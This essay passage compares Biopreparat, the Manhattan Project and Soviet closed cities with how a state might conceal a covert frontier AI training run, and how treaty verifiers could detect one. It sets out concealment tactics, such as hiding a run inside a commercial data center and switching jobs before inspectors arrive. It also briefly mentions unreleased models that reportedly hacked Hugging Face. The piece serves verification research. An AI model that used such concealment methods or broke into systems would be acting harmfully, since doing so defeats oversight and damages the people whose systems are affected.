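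In November 1986, before any foreign inspectors had visited, the Politburo discussed destroying the country's stocks of biological weapons because a planned treaty on chemical weapons might bring inspectors to Soviet sites. The Politburo meant to continue the research, and the military and Biopreparat delayed the destruction for years.

Alibekov left for the United States in 1992 and changed his name to Ken Alibek. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, he says he gave American officials "their first comprehensive picture" of the program. He had spent 17 years in Biopreparat and helped run all of it, whereas Pasechnik had run one institute.

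Historians have since corrected part of the defectors' story. Alibek described long-range missiles with biological warheads, and Davis reports that such missiles were ready before 1985, but Leitenberg found no evidence of them. According to CISSM's presentation, Alibek did not mention them in his debriefings, American intelligence does not believe they existed, and one such project began in the 1970s but stalled. Zilinskas adds that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know how the military meant to use the weapons, so their answers about this were educated guesses. Defectors were valuable witnesses to the institutes where they had worked, but less reliable about the military side, which compartmentalization had kept from them.

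### From first suspicion to admission

Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. He told President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were true, and publicly confirmed the one about Sverdlovsk that May.

| Event | Date | Years after the expansion was approved |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty takes effect | March 1975 | 3 |
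| Reports of the Sverdlovsk outbreak reach the West | October 1979 | 8 |
| Pasechnik defects | October 1989 | 18 |
| Yeltsin admits the violation to Bush | February 1992 | 20 |
| Meselson and colleagues publish their study | November 1994 | 23 |

The most discouraging part of this record is the ten years that passed between suspicion and firm knowledge. American agencies had a plausible theory by early 1980 but could not test it in a way that would persuade a skeptical scientist. Firm knowledge did not end the program. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when American and British officials pressed Soviet leaders about it, without success. They did so in private, partly to avoid weakening Gorbachev.

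Russia promised in September 1992 to open its military laboratories. The agreement gave Russia matching rights to visit Western sites, and Russian negotiators stalled by arguing over definitions and access to American laboratories abroad until the talks ended in 1996. A wider attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) describes how the American delegation then tried to end the negotiating mandate less than two hours before a review conference was due to close.

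Foreigners gained access to Biopreparat's former institutes, mostly through American and European programs that paid to convert the institutes to civilian work. The three main military laboratories were still closed to them when Leitenberg testified in 2014. Zilinskas reports that since 1999 Russia has withdrawn Yeltsin's admission and again says that the Soviet program was purely defensive.

### An AI company as cover

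A commercial AI developer would provide better cover than Biopreparat did. If Davis is right, Biopreparat's institutes devoted about 15 percent of their effort to civilian work to hide the rest. A covert training run that used 5 percent of the chips at a large commercial site would leave the other 95 percent doing the work the company described.

A visit to a data center would also reveal less than a visit to a Biopreparat site. Soviet officials had to scrub tanks and empty laboratories, and the empty rooms made visitors suspicious. A data center operator could switch to a different job just before visitors arrived, and the machines would look as busy as usual. Visitors could detect the switch only from trustworthy logs, which no treaty yet requires.

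Biopreparat gives reason to doubt that employees would quickly reveal a covert AI project. It employed tens of thousands of people, yet it existed for more than 15 years before a senior scientist defected. If the share of staff with full clearance had been the same across all 50,000 employees as it was at Vector, only about 360 people would have had official access to the truth about the program. But the Soviet Union controlled travel, jobs and the press. An AI company whose staff can resign and join a competitor would find it harder to keep them quiet for so long.

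Chips are the clearest difference between a concealed AI project and Biopreparat. The Soviet Union could get Biopreparat's main equipment from its own industry and its allies', including the largest fermenters from East Germany, without depending on its rivals. Outsiders can at least roughly count a country's AI chips, so rivals are unlikely to underestimate its total compute by a factor of ten, as Western agencies underestimated Biopreparat. But a count would not reveal how a company was using a small share of its chips, such as a twentieth.

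Accidents might expose an AI project sooner. The KGB could confiscate hospital records in Sverdlovsk because the victims lived in a closed Soviet city. When unreleased American models reportedly hacked Hugging Face, the evidence was on another company's computers. If a covert project's model broke into foreign systems, the state behind it could not seize all the logs, though investigators would still have to work out whose model it was.

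Biopreparat was also slow. By 1990 its scientists had tested new weapons, but the Soviet stockpile still contained only older types, so when the program was exposed after 18 years, it had not yet delivered most of what its founders promised. An AI project exposed after one-tenth of that time would have had almost 22 months, enough to complete the 90-day training run seven times.

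## Secrecy in the Manhattan Project and the Soviet closed cities

Thirty years before Biopreparat, the US Army used compartmentalization on a much larger scale in the Manhattan Project, its wartime program to build an atomic bomb. President Roosevelt authorized the project in a March 1942 note that asked for "absolute secrecy". The historian Alex Wellerstein, who has published the note, explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to read the phrase as an order to hide even the project's existence. They hid the bomb from most of the public and most of the people building it, but not from Soviet intelligence.

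### Need to know

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project from September 1942, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official American history from the National Counterintelligence Center, describes how managers applied his need-to-know rule by dividing employees into small teams and forbidding them to inspect or discuss one another's work. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

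Groves's staff applied the same rules to suppliers. They split up the blueprints for the production plants so that no single reader could work out what a plant was for. They also had companies make and assemble equipment in different places, and told plant managers to spread orders for raw materials among several firms.

Code names hid the subject of the work. Los Alamos was Site Y, plutonium was 94, and the physicist Arthur Compton traveled as A. H. Comas. Time's *Atomic Age* mentions the cover name of Compton's laboratory in Chicago, the Metallurgical Laboratory. William Wilcox, a chemist at Oak Ridge, recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (2006) that he worked with uranium every day but had to call it "Tuballoy" and was threatened with prison if he called it anything else.

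The three main sites were far from large cities and from one another. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State produced plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bomb. Oak Ridge grew to 75,000 people, which made it the fifth-largest city in Tennessee, but official maps left it out, according to Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data. An Oak Ridge veteran said in an interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project that the plutonium reactors were put in Washington State rather than at Oak Ridge partly because traces of radioactivity would have reached nearby Knoxville and revealed the secret.

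Because workers needed some idea of what they were doing, managers at Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant gave them a plausible but false account of the process and its product, and warned them to keep that account secret too. At most sites, security officers asked people to stay quiet out of patriotism, without telling them what they were protecting.

Press censorship was voluntary. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium and a list of other subjects. Groves had worried that such a request might do more harm than good, and editors could indeed learn from the list what the government wanted to hide. The censors also persuaded him to let newspapers near Oak Ridge and Hanford print some local news. The Army had evicted many people from their land at Hanford, and some had gone to court, so complete silence in the local press would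 have drawn more attention than limited coverage.

### Half a million workers

The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944, according to *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people, or one American in 250, worked on it at some point before the end of the war. The total is so much higher because turnover was high. Construction crews at Hanford lost 20 percent of their workers in an average month. If the whole project lost 17 percent a month, the rate that best fits Wellerstein's data, about 21,000 people left in a peak month and took what they knew with them.

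Most of the project's workers knew very little about its purpose. In August 1945 *Life* magazine estimated that a few dozen people had understood the project's full meaning and that perhaps a thousand others had known it involved atoms. That would be about 0.8 percent of the peak workforce, close to the share with full clearance at Biopreparat's Vector institute. *Life*'s figure is probably too low, because the laboratories in Chicago, Berkeley and Los Alamos employed several thousand people, many of them scientists who almost certainly knew the work involved atoms. But construction workers and plant operators greatly outnumbered the scientists. According to the Department of Energy, many employees learned what they had been making when they heard radio reports about Hiroshima.

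Building the plants therefore exposed the secret to far fewer people than were on the payroll. A carpenter who quit Hanford could tell people that the government was building something enormous in the desert, but not that it would make plutonium.

### What secrecy cost

Physicists were used to publishing their results and criticizing one another's. Before the war, scientists generally believed that secrecy would slow and corrupt research (Physics Today, 1976). Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had pressed his colleagues in 1939 to stop publishing on uranium, became one of the strongest critics of the Army's secrecy rules. After the war, he told Congress that because of compartmentalization, it took 18 months longer to realize that enough uranium-235 could be made for a bomb.

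Nobody can test Szilard's figure, and the bomb also had to wait for enormous plants that would have taken time to build however freely scientists talked. But other scientists agreed that secrecy had hindered the work. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month and compared working under the rules to having "three hands tied behind your back". James Franck, a more moderate critic, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had needed to be strict, but said the country had wasted talent and lost time as a result. Groves thought the rules had made people more efficient by keeping them to their own jobs.

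The argument was sharpest over Los Alamos, where the hardest problems crossed several fields. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly meetings at which senior scientists could discuss the whole bomb. In a June 1943 memo, he sought a compromise between the free exchange most of them wanted and the strict separation Groves preferred. Scientists could talk fairly openly inside the laboratory, while a fence, mail censorship and limited contact with other sites were meant to keep information from leaving. That same month, an agreement between Los Alamos and the Chicago laboratory named the people who could exchange information and listed the subjects they could not discuss, including the production reactors and the timetable.

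The best-documented harm came from the secrecy between Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist, described it in a later talk, *Los Alamos From Below*. Oak Ridge was having trouble measuring how much uranium-235 its samples contained, so Los Alamos sent the physicist Emilio Segrè to help, over the Army's objections. Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution through the plant and learned that they planned to handle enriched uranium the same way.

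A uranium-235 atom that absorbs a neutron can split and release more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and expected never to have that much in one place at the Oak Ridge plant. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. By Feynman's account, a hundredth as much material could start a chain reaction in water. The radiation could have killed people nearby, though the material would not have exploded like a bomb. The engineers at Oak Ridge did not know this because secrecy rules kept information about slow neutrons from them.

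Feynman inspected the plant and found boxes of uranium stacked on both sides of the same wall. An officer asked him to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman refused because he thought nobody could follow such rules reliably without understanding them. A colonel considered this for five minutes and then let him explain. The engineers then spaced out the boxes, added neutron-absorbing cadmium to the solutions and began to redesign the plant.

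Feynman saw a smaller version of the problem at Los Alamos, where young soldiers ran calculations on IBM punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them about the bomb, they began working nights and inventing faster methods, and finished nine problems in three months. The explanation may not account for all of this ninefold increase in speed, because Feynman had also just replaced a supervisor who had become absorbed in playing with the machines.

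Secrecy also saved some time. The Department of Energy's history argues that secrecy let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. Almost nobody in Congress knew about the project until February 1944, when its leaders needed at least $600 million for the following year and briefed three senior members of the House. Project officials feared Congress for good reason. Wellerstein points out that members of Congress could have cut the project's funding, whereas German knowledge of the bomb probably could not have stopped the project.

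### Leaks at home

Information about the Manhattan Project often leaked in small ways. Security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or mishandled information, most of them careless rather than deliberate, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). In 1943, several ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

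Feynman remembered the authorities telling physicists at Princeton not to buy their train tickets to Albuquerque at the small station there, because so many sales might look suspicious. He assumed everyone else would obey, so he bought his there anyway. The laboratory had been shipping crates of equipment to Albuquerque through the same station for weeks, and the clerk, who had noticed them, was pleased to learn who they were for.

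The worst press leak appeared in a Cleveland newspaper in March 1944. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints the article by John Raper, who had been on vacation in New Mexico. Raper named Los Alamos and Oppenheimer, guessed that 5,000 to 6,000 people lived there, and reported rumors of huge explosions. He also repeated local theories that the laboratory was making poison gas or a beam that could stop aircraft engines. Groves blocked any follow-up stories and considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

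Some people correctly guessed the project's purpose. In February 1945 Congressman Albert Engel wrote to the secretary of war about rumors that scientists were "breaking down the atom" and that a barrel of the result could destroy Berlin. Around the same time, visiting Indian scientists asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. When security officers looked for a leak, the visitors said they had deduced what was going on, as any technically trained person could. Wellerstein thinks the atomic weapon was something of an "open secret" in Washington by then, according to the History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*.

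The Army hid the purpose of the sites much better than it hid their construction. Most Americans who noticed the sites did not know what they were for, and Groves's officers found no German or Japanese espionage against the project. Wellerstein attributes this partly to luck. An enemy agent who had read Raper's article and looked up Oppenheimer's field would have had good reason to visit Santa Fe.

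### What Soviet intelligence learned

Soviet intelligence did much better, although the Soviet Union was an American ally. Soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Soviet sources reported that Britain and the United States were working on a fission weapon, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*. The Army had not yet taken charge of the American program.

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, reached the same conclusion in 1942 without access to secret reports. He noticed that articles on nuclear fission had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he inferred that Western scientists were working on a bomb and that their governments had classified the research. He wrote to Stalin that spring to urge a Soviet program.

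Flerov had a personal reason to notice the silence, because American physicists had hardly responded after he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. According to Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, a Soviet physicist later recalled that this lack of response helped convince his colleagues that the Americans were building a bomb.

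The censorship of journals denied rivals the results, as intended, but it also let a specialist infer that there were results worth hiding. Flerov could not learn from it where the work was being done, how far it had got or which methods had succeeded. Soviet leaders also had their agents' reports, so his letter was probably less important than its fame suggests. But his method required only a library and someone who knew which names and topics should appear in the journals, so it could also work against AI researchers who stop publishing.

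Soviet agents supplied the details. American counterintelligence officers found informants at the Berkeley laboratory in 1943 and at Chicago in 1944, and had them dismissed or moved to harmless Army posts. The officers believed they had prevented the loss of any substantial amount of information, according to a page of the project's internal history that was released after the Federation of American Scientists noticed it was missing.

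Security officers at Los Alamos read the mail and listened to telephone calls but caught no spies, as Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?*. At least three people there were passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, had been doing so since 1941 and worked on the design of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall was a teenage physicist, and David Greenglass was an Army machinist. British authorities arrested Fuchs in 1950, and Greenglass was arrested a few months later. Hall was never prosecuted, and the public did not learn of his spying until the 1990s.

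Compartmentalization limited what Greenglass could reveal to the parts that passed through his workshop and the talk he overheard. It did little against Fuchs, whose job required the information the Soviet Union most wanted. Oppenheimer's open meetings may have helped the two physicists, but Fuchs would have known the bomb's design without them.

Project leaders knowingly took risks with scientists because they had few to choose from. In July 1943, Groves cleared Oppenheimer because speed was "paramount", against the advice of a security officer who suspected that Oppenheimer was still connected to the Communist Party. There is no good evidence that Oppenheimer was a spy, so in that case Groves's judgment was better than the rules.

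The first Soviet bomb, tested on August 29, 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design. Some historians say the spies saved the Soviet project a year or two, while others argue that Soviet scientists spent much of that time checking the stolen information and that a shortage of uranium ore limited their progress anyway.

### Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-40

Wellerstein cites estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the Soviet bomb, not many more than the American total. The Soviet government had much more power over its workers than the American government did. It put the most sensitive work in closed cities, ten of which eventually served the nuclear program. Arzamas-16, founded in 1946 around a former monastery at Sarov, about 400 kilometers east of Moscow, designed the weapons. Chelyabinsk-40, in the southern Urals, made plutonium at a complex now called Mayak. Prisoners did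 much of the early construction in both places.

Soviet mapmakers left both cities off their maps. Each took its name from another city, with a number added in the style of a postal code. A letter addressed to Chelyabinsk-40 seemed to be going to a district of Chelyabinsk, which was actually about 70 kilometers from the closed city. Chelyabinsk-40 was later renamed Chelyabinsk-65 and is now called Ozyorsk.

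Fences and armed guards surrounded the cities, and visitors needed special permission. In the first years, most residents of Chelyabinsk-40 could not leave even for a vacation. The rules relaxed in the mid-1950s, but residents still needed passes and had to lie about where they lived. In return they had better housing, schools, wages and food than most Soviet citizens. In *Plutopia* (2013), the historian Kate Brown compares Chelyabinsk-40 with Richland, the town built for Hanford's workers, and argues that people in both accepted health risks and limits on their freedom in exchange for comfort and security.

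These privileges were also a means of control. Residents of Chelyabinsk-40 had good reason not to talk, because losing the right to live there meant losing an apartment and well-stocked shops as well as a job. American workers at Hanford, by contrast, could quit if they disliked the barracks, and thousands did every month.

The United States had no equivalent of Fuchs inside these cities. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. Secrecy hid the reactor and the laboratory until they had produced a bomb, which the Soviet Union tested that August. American officials found out only when an Air Force plane collected radioactive dust over the Pacific in early September.

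Some of the first inside accounts came from German and Austrian specialists whom the Soviet Union had taken east in 1945. Most worked at separate institutes on the Black Sea coast or near Moscow, and the Soviet authorities moved many to less sensitive work for several years before letting them go home in the 1950s. Western interviewers therefore heard about uranium processing and enrichment research, but little that was recent and almost nothing about bomb design. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who returned in 1956, was an important exception because he described an efficient Soviet centrifuge. European engineers later built on the design, and Pakistan copied their machines and supplied the technology to Iran.

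Electricity was another clue. In 1958 Charles Reeves, a Boston Edison engineer advising the CIA, studied a photograph of a Sverdlovsk control room in the Soviet magazine *Ogonek*. The photograph showed part of a diagram of the regional power grid on the wall behind the operators, which the censors had apparently not expected anyone to read. Reeves combined it with other scraps of published information to estimate how much power the nuclear plants in the Urals were receiving.

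Leaving closed cities off maps hid them from Soviet travelers but not from American U-2 aircraft, which began photographing Soviet territory from about 20 kilometers up in 1956. In August 1957 they covered the test site at Semipalatinsk and the closed plutonium city of Tomsk-7. Photographs of reactors, cooling systems and power lines helped analysts estimate how much bomb material a site could make. They were less useful for a design laboratory like Arzamas-16, where the important work was on paper. On May 1, 1960, a Soviet missile brought down Gary Powers's U-2 near Sverdlovsk, on a flight whose targets included the Mayak complex. That ended the overflights, but American satellites began returning film in August.

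### The Kyshtym accident

On September 29, 1957, a tank of liquid radioactive waste exploded at Mayak. Its cooling system had failed, and the waste heated up and dried out until its salts detonated. The explosion released about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Most of it fell close to the tank, but about a tenth drifted northeast in a plume some 300 kilometers long. Historians call it the Kyshtym accident, after the nearest town shown on maps, because Mayak's closed city, Chelyabinsk-40, was left off them.

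People in the region saw a strange glow in the sky, which a Chelyabinsk newspaper explained as the northern lights. Soldiers moved about 1,000 people out of the worst-hit villages within ten days. Over the next two years the authorities evacuated roughly 10,000 in all and did not tell most of them why.

| Who found out | When | How |
|---|---|---|
| Plant managers and Soviet leaders | Within days | Reports from the site |
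| The CIA | By about 1959 | Secondhand reports, with few reliable details |
| Western scientists and newspaper readers | November 1976 | An article by Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist |
| The Soviet public, officially | 1989 | A government admission |

Vague stories of a Soviet nuclear disaster had appeared in European newspapers in 1958 and 1959, but few people took them seriously. When Medvedev mentioned the accident in *New Scientist* in 1976, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority called it "rubbish". Medvedev then looked for evidence in Soviet scientific journals, much as Flerov had searched American ones.

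Soviet ecologists had published many studies of how radioactive strontium and cesium moved through plants, fish and mammals. They presented the contamination as experimental and did not say where it was. Medvedev noticed that some studies involved whole lakes and large animal populations, a far larger area than anyone would contaminate for an experiment. He worked out from the species, the dates and the mix of radioactive elements that an accident had happened in the Urals in the late 1950s. Scientists at Oak Ridge reached a similar conclusion and also found that the names of more than 30 small communities had disappeared from later Soviet maps of the area.

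Censors had removed the accident and its location from each paper, but the papers together still contained enough facts for an expert to work out both. The censors had kept the secret from the public for 19 years and from most of the victims for more than 30. The CIA had known for most of that time that something had happened, but it said nothing publicly until 1977, when a Freedom of Information Act request forced it to release some of its files. Critics suspected that it had wanted to protect the American nuclear industry, though an intelligence agency also has ordinary reasons not to reveal its sources.

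## Keeping an AI research team secret

The Manhattan Project needed half a million workers largely because it had to build its own uranium and plutonium plants. A covert AI project could buy its chips and would need far fewer people. But its most important staff would be specialists with public careers, and former colleagues might notice if they disappeared.

### How many people it would take

The most detailed count of the people who build frontier AI is in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It adds up the contributors that six developers named for one model each. The lists ranged from 168 people for Kimi K2, a Chinese model, to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, and totaled 2,708. Anthropic, xAI and some others don't publish such lists, so the MIRI team raised the total to about 5,000, which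 means nearly half of that figure is a guess.

Scher and colleagues add that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to progress. They base this on a common belief in the industry and on a 2025 interview in which David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge compute budget to develop a frontier model. Luan was giving an opinion about talent, and a project would also need many merely competent people.

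The lists for individual models are a better guide to the size of one team. DeepSeek named 199 people for its V3 model, though such lists can include people who labeled data or did legal work. The table gives estimates of the staff needed for the opening example, a run on 10,000 H100s in a new building. Only the first row is supported by published evidence.

| Role | People | Basis | What they would learn |
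|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 150–300 | Contributor lists for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 | The model's abilities, and usually the size of the run |
| Data center staff | 30–60 | Guess, assuming shifts around the clock | That the site runs thousands of AI chips |
| Builders | 300–1,000 | Guess | That the building has heavy power and cooling |
| Suppliers and brokers | 50–200 | Guess | What they themselves sold |
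| Officials and guards | 50–100 | Guess | Anything from the whole plan to nothing |

The total is roughly 600 to 1,700 people. The data center would need technicians on every shift because hardware fails often. At the failure rate Meta experienced with Llama 3, a training run on 10,000 chips would stop about every five hours, or more than 400 times in 90 days. A project inside an existing commercial data center would need no builders and few new technicians, so its main problem would be hiding the researchers.

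### What missing researchers leave behind

Flerov's method of noticing which papers had stopped appearing would work less well on AI companies, because they have already stopped publishing much of their best work for commercial reasons. OpenAI described the design, data and training recipe of GPT-3 in detail in 2020, and Google published similarly useful research in 2022. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* urges employees to press their companies to resume publishing such research.

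Researchers also stop publishing when they change jobs, become managers or have children. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. If 5 percent of them stopped publishing in a year for ordinary reasons, a covert team of 200 would be hidden among 3,500 others. An analyst would do better to look for a cluster of departures, such as 40 specialists in large-scale training who left companies in the same city within a few months.

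A cluster of disappearances might be hard to avoid. The contributor lists for DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 contain 544 names between them. If China took 200 of these people for a covert project, more than a third would be missing from the companies' next papers, and recruiters and former classmates would notice too. The state could instead train younger people unknown to foreigners, though that would take years. It could also leave everyone in their current jobs, which is the great advantage of running a project inside a real company.

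Recruitment leaves financial traces. Scher (2026) suggests in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that intelligence agencies look for unusual hiring and chip rentals in financial records. An obscure institute that suddenly started paying salaries as high as a top AI company's would be worth investigating.

Changes of employer can be public and still go unnoticed. The Cipher Brief describes the case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer accused of stealing AI secrets. Within weeks of the first alleged theft, a Beijing company offered to make him chief technology officer, and later announced his appointment publicly. He then founded his own AI startup. He told Google about neither position, and Google detected his unauthorized uploads only in December 2023. Someone with a reason to search for his name in Chinese might have exposed him sooner.

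### China's limits on travel

China has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, since the beginning of 2026, according to unnamed sources who spoke to Bloomberg. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) summarizes the Bloomberg report in Ukrainian. In September the sources said the limits had spread to startup founders and the heads of strategically important companies. The spouses and children of some executives now need Beijing's permission even for a short trip abroad.

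Border rules that took effect on September 15 give China's government broader legal power to stop citizens from leaving. It can stop those who have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving* (2026). The country's internet regulator said the border rules were aimed at illegal activity and would not affect ordinary travelers.

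These limits are poor evidence of a covert project, because they apply to well-known people at companies that release their models openly, and China has an obvious commercial motive for imposing them. In April it blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese roots, apparently because it feared losing the technology.

The travel limits would still help a covert project. A researcher who stops attending foreign conferences no longer stands out if hundreds of others have stopped too. Foreign intelligence officers also lose the chance to meet these people abroad, and a would-be defector whose children cannot leave the country has a strong reason to stay silent. But a foreign agency that obtained the list of restricted people would know whom Beijing considers most important.

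### Why AI research is hard to divide

General Groves was able to have different companies make the parts of a uranium plant because engineers had specified each part in advance. Few parts of an AI model can be specified that way. The model's quality depends on how the data, the training method and the hardware work together, and researchers learn what works by trying things. If a model suddenly starts getting worse during training, the cause may be bad data, a software bug, a faulty chip or an unstable method, so the people looking for it need to be able to check all of these.

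Researchers usually share code, a cluster of chips and a record of past experiments. Anyone who uses the cluster can see roughly how many chips other jobs are taking. Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so staff who test ideas on small models also need to know the results of the large runs. Hiding those results from them would waste much of the team's time.

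The secret behind a better training method may be a few sentences that an engineer can remember, whereas the atomic bomb's secrets included detailed designs for factories. Engineers often change companies and talk to friends at others, and they can take ideas with them. A covert team would benefit from what it learned this way, but any of its members could reveal something in the same conversations.

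Isolating the staff would stop the conversations, but it might also keep people from joining. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball predicts that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would go to a startup instead. According to the article, government background checks can take years, and by one measure nearly half of the top research talent is originally from China. An American project would have difficulty clearing many of them. China would have less trouble with vetting, and its researchers have less freedom to refuse.

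### A small group with a narrow task

Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND study on protecting AI models, told AI Frontiers that most work in a laboratory doesn't require direct access to the full model's weights, so only the small groups that handle them would have to follow the most extreme isolation rules. A state could similarly tell 20 people the real purpose of a model while several hundred others thought they were building a commercial product.

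Nevo was talking about preventing the theft of model weights. Compartmentalization does this more easily than it hides a project's existence, because an engineer who never handles the weights can still know that a huge training run is under way. Nevo's argument works best when the run isn't secret and the state hides only what it plans to do with the resulting model.

A small team could also do research that needs very little equipment. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than a single server of eight H100s. Five people in an office could do such work, and Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of that size. The team would still need a large training run to prove that its method worked at full scale, so it could hide a discovery much more easily than a finished frontier model.

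### What automation changes

If AI systems did the research, fewer people would have to keep the project secret. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October the company's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were completing an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code for serving models.

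OpenAI says people are still central to its work, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. In the company's September figures, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to step in, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI. OpenAI also said in September that its agents did 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand over, not how many people the agents could replace.

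A simple calculation gives an idea of what a smaller team would gain. Biopreparat had perhaps 360 people with full clearance and lost its first senior defector after 15 years, which is about one leak per 5,400 person-years, or 0.02 percent per person each year. Suppose the rate would be five times higher in a country where people can travel and change jobs freely. The chance of at least one leak in a year would then be:

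| People who know the secret | Closed society (0.02% each) | Open society (0.1% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 63% |
| 200 | 4% | 18% |
| 50 | 1% | 5% |

Both rates are very rough, since one comes from a single defector and the other is an assumption. If agents took over 46 percent of a 200-person team's work, leaving 108 people, the chance in an open society would fall from 18 to about 10 percent. The real gain would probably be smaller, because OpenAI's 46 percent figure covers only tasks its staff chose to give to agents.

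AI agents are best at routine jobs such as watching training runs, so a project that used them to cut staff would keep the senior researchers who understand the whole plan. Any one of these researchers could reveal as much as a dozen compartmentalized technicians. But 20 people are much easier than 200 to vet, pay well and monitor.

Automation replaces people with computing power, which foreign agencies can measure better than loyalty. OpenAI says its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. For 200 researchers over 90 days, that is about $43 million, the same as the illustrative cost of renting 10,000 H100s in the opening example. List prices include a profit, so the AI agents would need fewer chips than this suggests, but a covert project would still have to hide them.

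OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Washington think tank IFP, finds that the evidence supports rapid progress toward full automation but is less informative about how much automation would speed up AI development. Scher expects full automation to make covert research harder to detect, because a state would need only chips and could copy its AI researchers as often as it liked.

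### What agents could give away

AI agents work from written instructions and produce written results, so the logs of an automated project would record nearly everything it had tried, whereas human researchers keep many of their plans in their heads. A hacker who copied the logs would learn more than most spies could. Deleting them would make it much harder for the project's staff to check the agents' work.

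Disconnecting the agents from the internet would protect the logs, though it would be less convenient. Nevo says there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its secrets. Connected agents could also expose the project through an accident like the Hugging Face hack.

A covert team could not safely rent its agents from a foreign company either. Many AI companies already scan user prompts and model outputs for prohibited uses, and Scher thinks they could easily scan for AI research too. The team would need a capable model of its own, or one with public weights, and would have to run it on its own chips.

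American companies worry about the same kinds of theft. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept up with Chinese efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). An American project hidden inside one of these companies would be exposed to the same spies.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and auditors

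Scher lists 28 ways to check whether a country is obeying limits on AI research, and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising for detecting covert projects. He suggests anonymous channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government caught running a covert project would not pay a fine, however, so treaty members would have to fund the rewards themselves.

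MIRI's draft treaty would protect researchers, suppliers, contractors and officials who report violations. It would make retaliation against them a breach of the treaty and cancel any secrecy agreement that stopped them from reporting. International nuclear inspections have no comparable protection for informants. But these protections would not help an engineer whom the secret police had already arrested, and a state willing to hide a frontier AI project would probably be willing to break the ban on retaliation too.

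Employees can report a false declaration only if they know what their employer declared. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest letting them read some of the employer's claims confidentially and meet inspectors regularly in person. If every employee has these meetings, attending one does not draw attention to a whistleblower.

Such meetings would not require a large organization. If two inspectors spent half a day with each of the 5,000 top researchers twice a year, the interviews would take 10,000 working days, or about 50 inspectors working 200 days each. Interviews can also catch people who don't mean to reveal anything, because a false account of two years' work is hard to keep consistent with the accounts of colleagues. The main weakness is that the researcher's own government might supervise the interview, and few people would expose a state secret in front of an official from that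 state. Both MIRI papers allow such supervision to prevent misconduct.

Scher also discusses lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable, and sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit for a covert project. Stings would make researchers suspicious of private offers but would do little against a government that ordered its citizens to take part.

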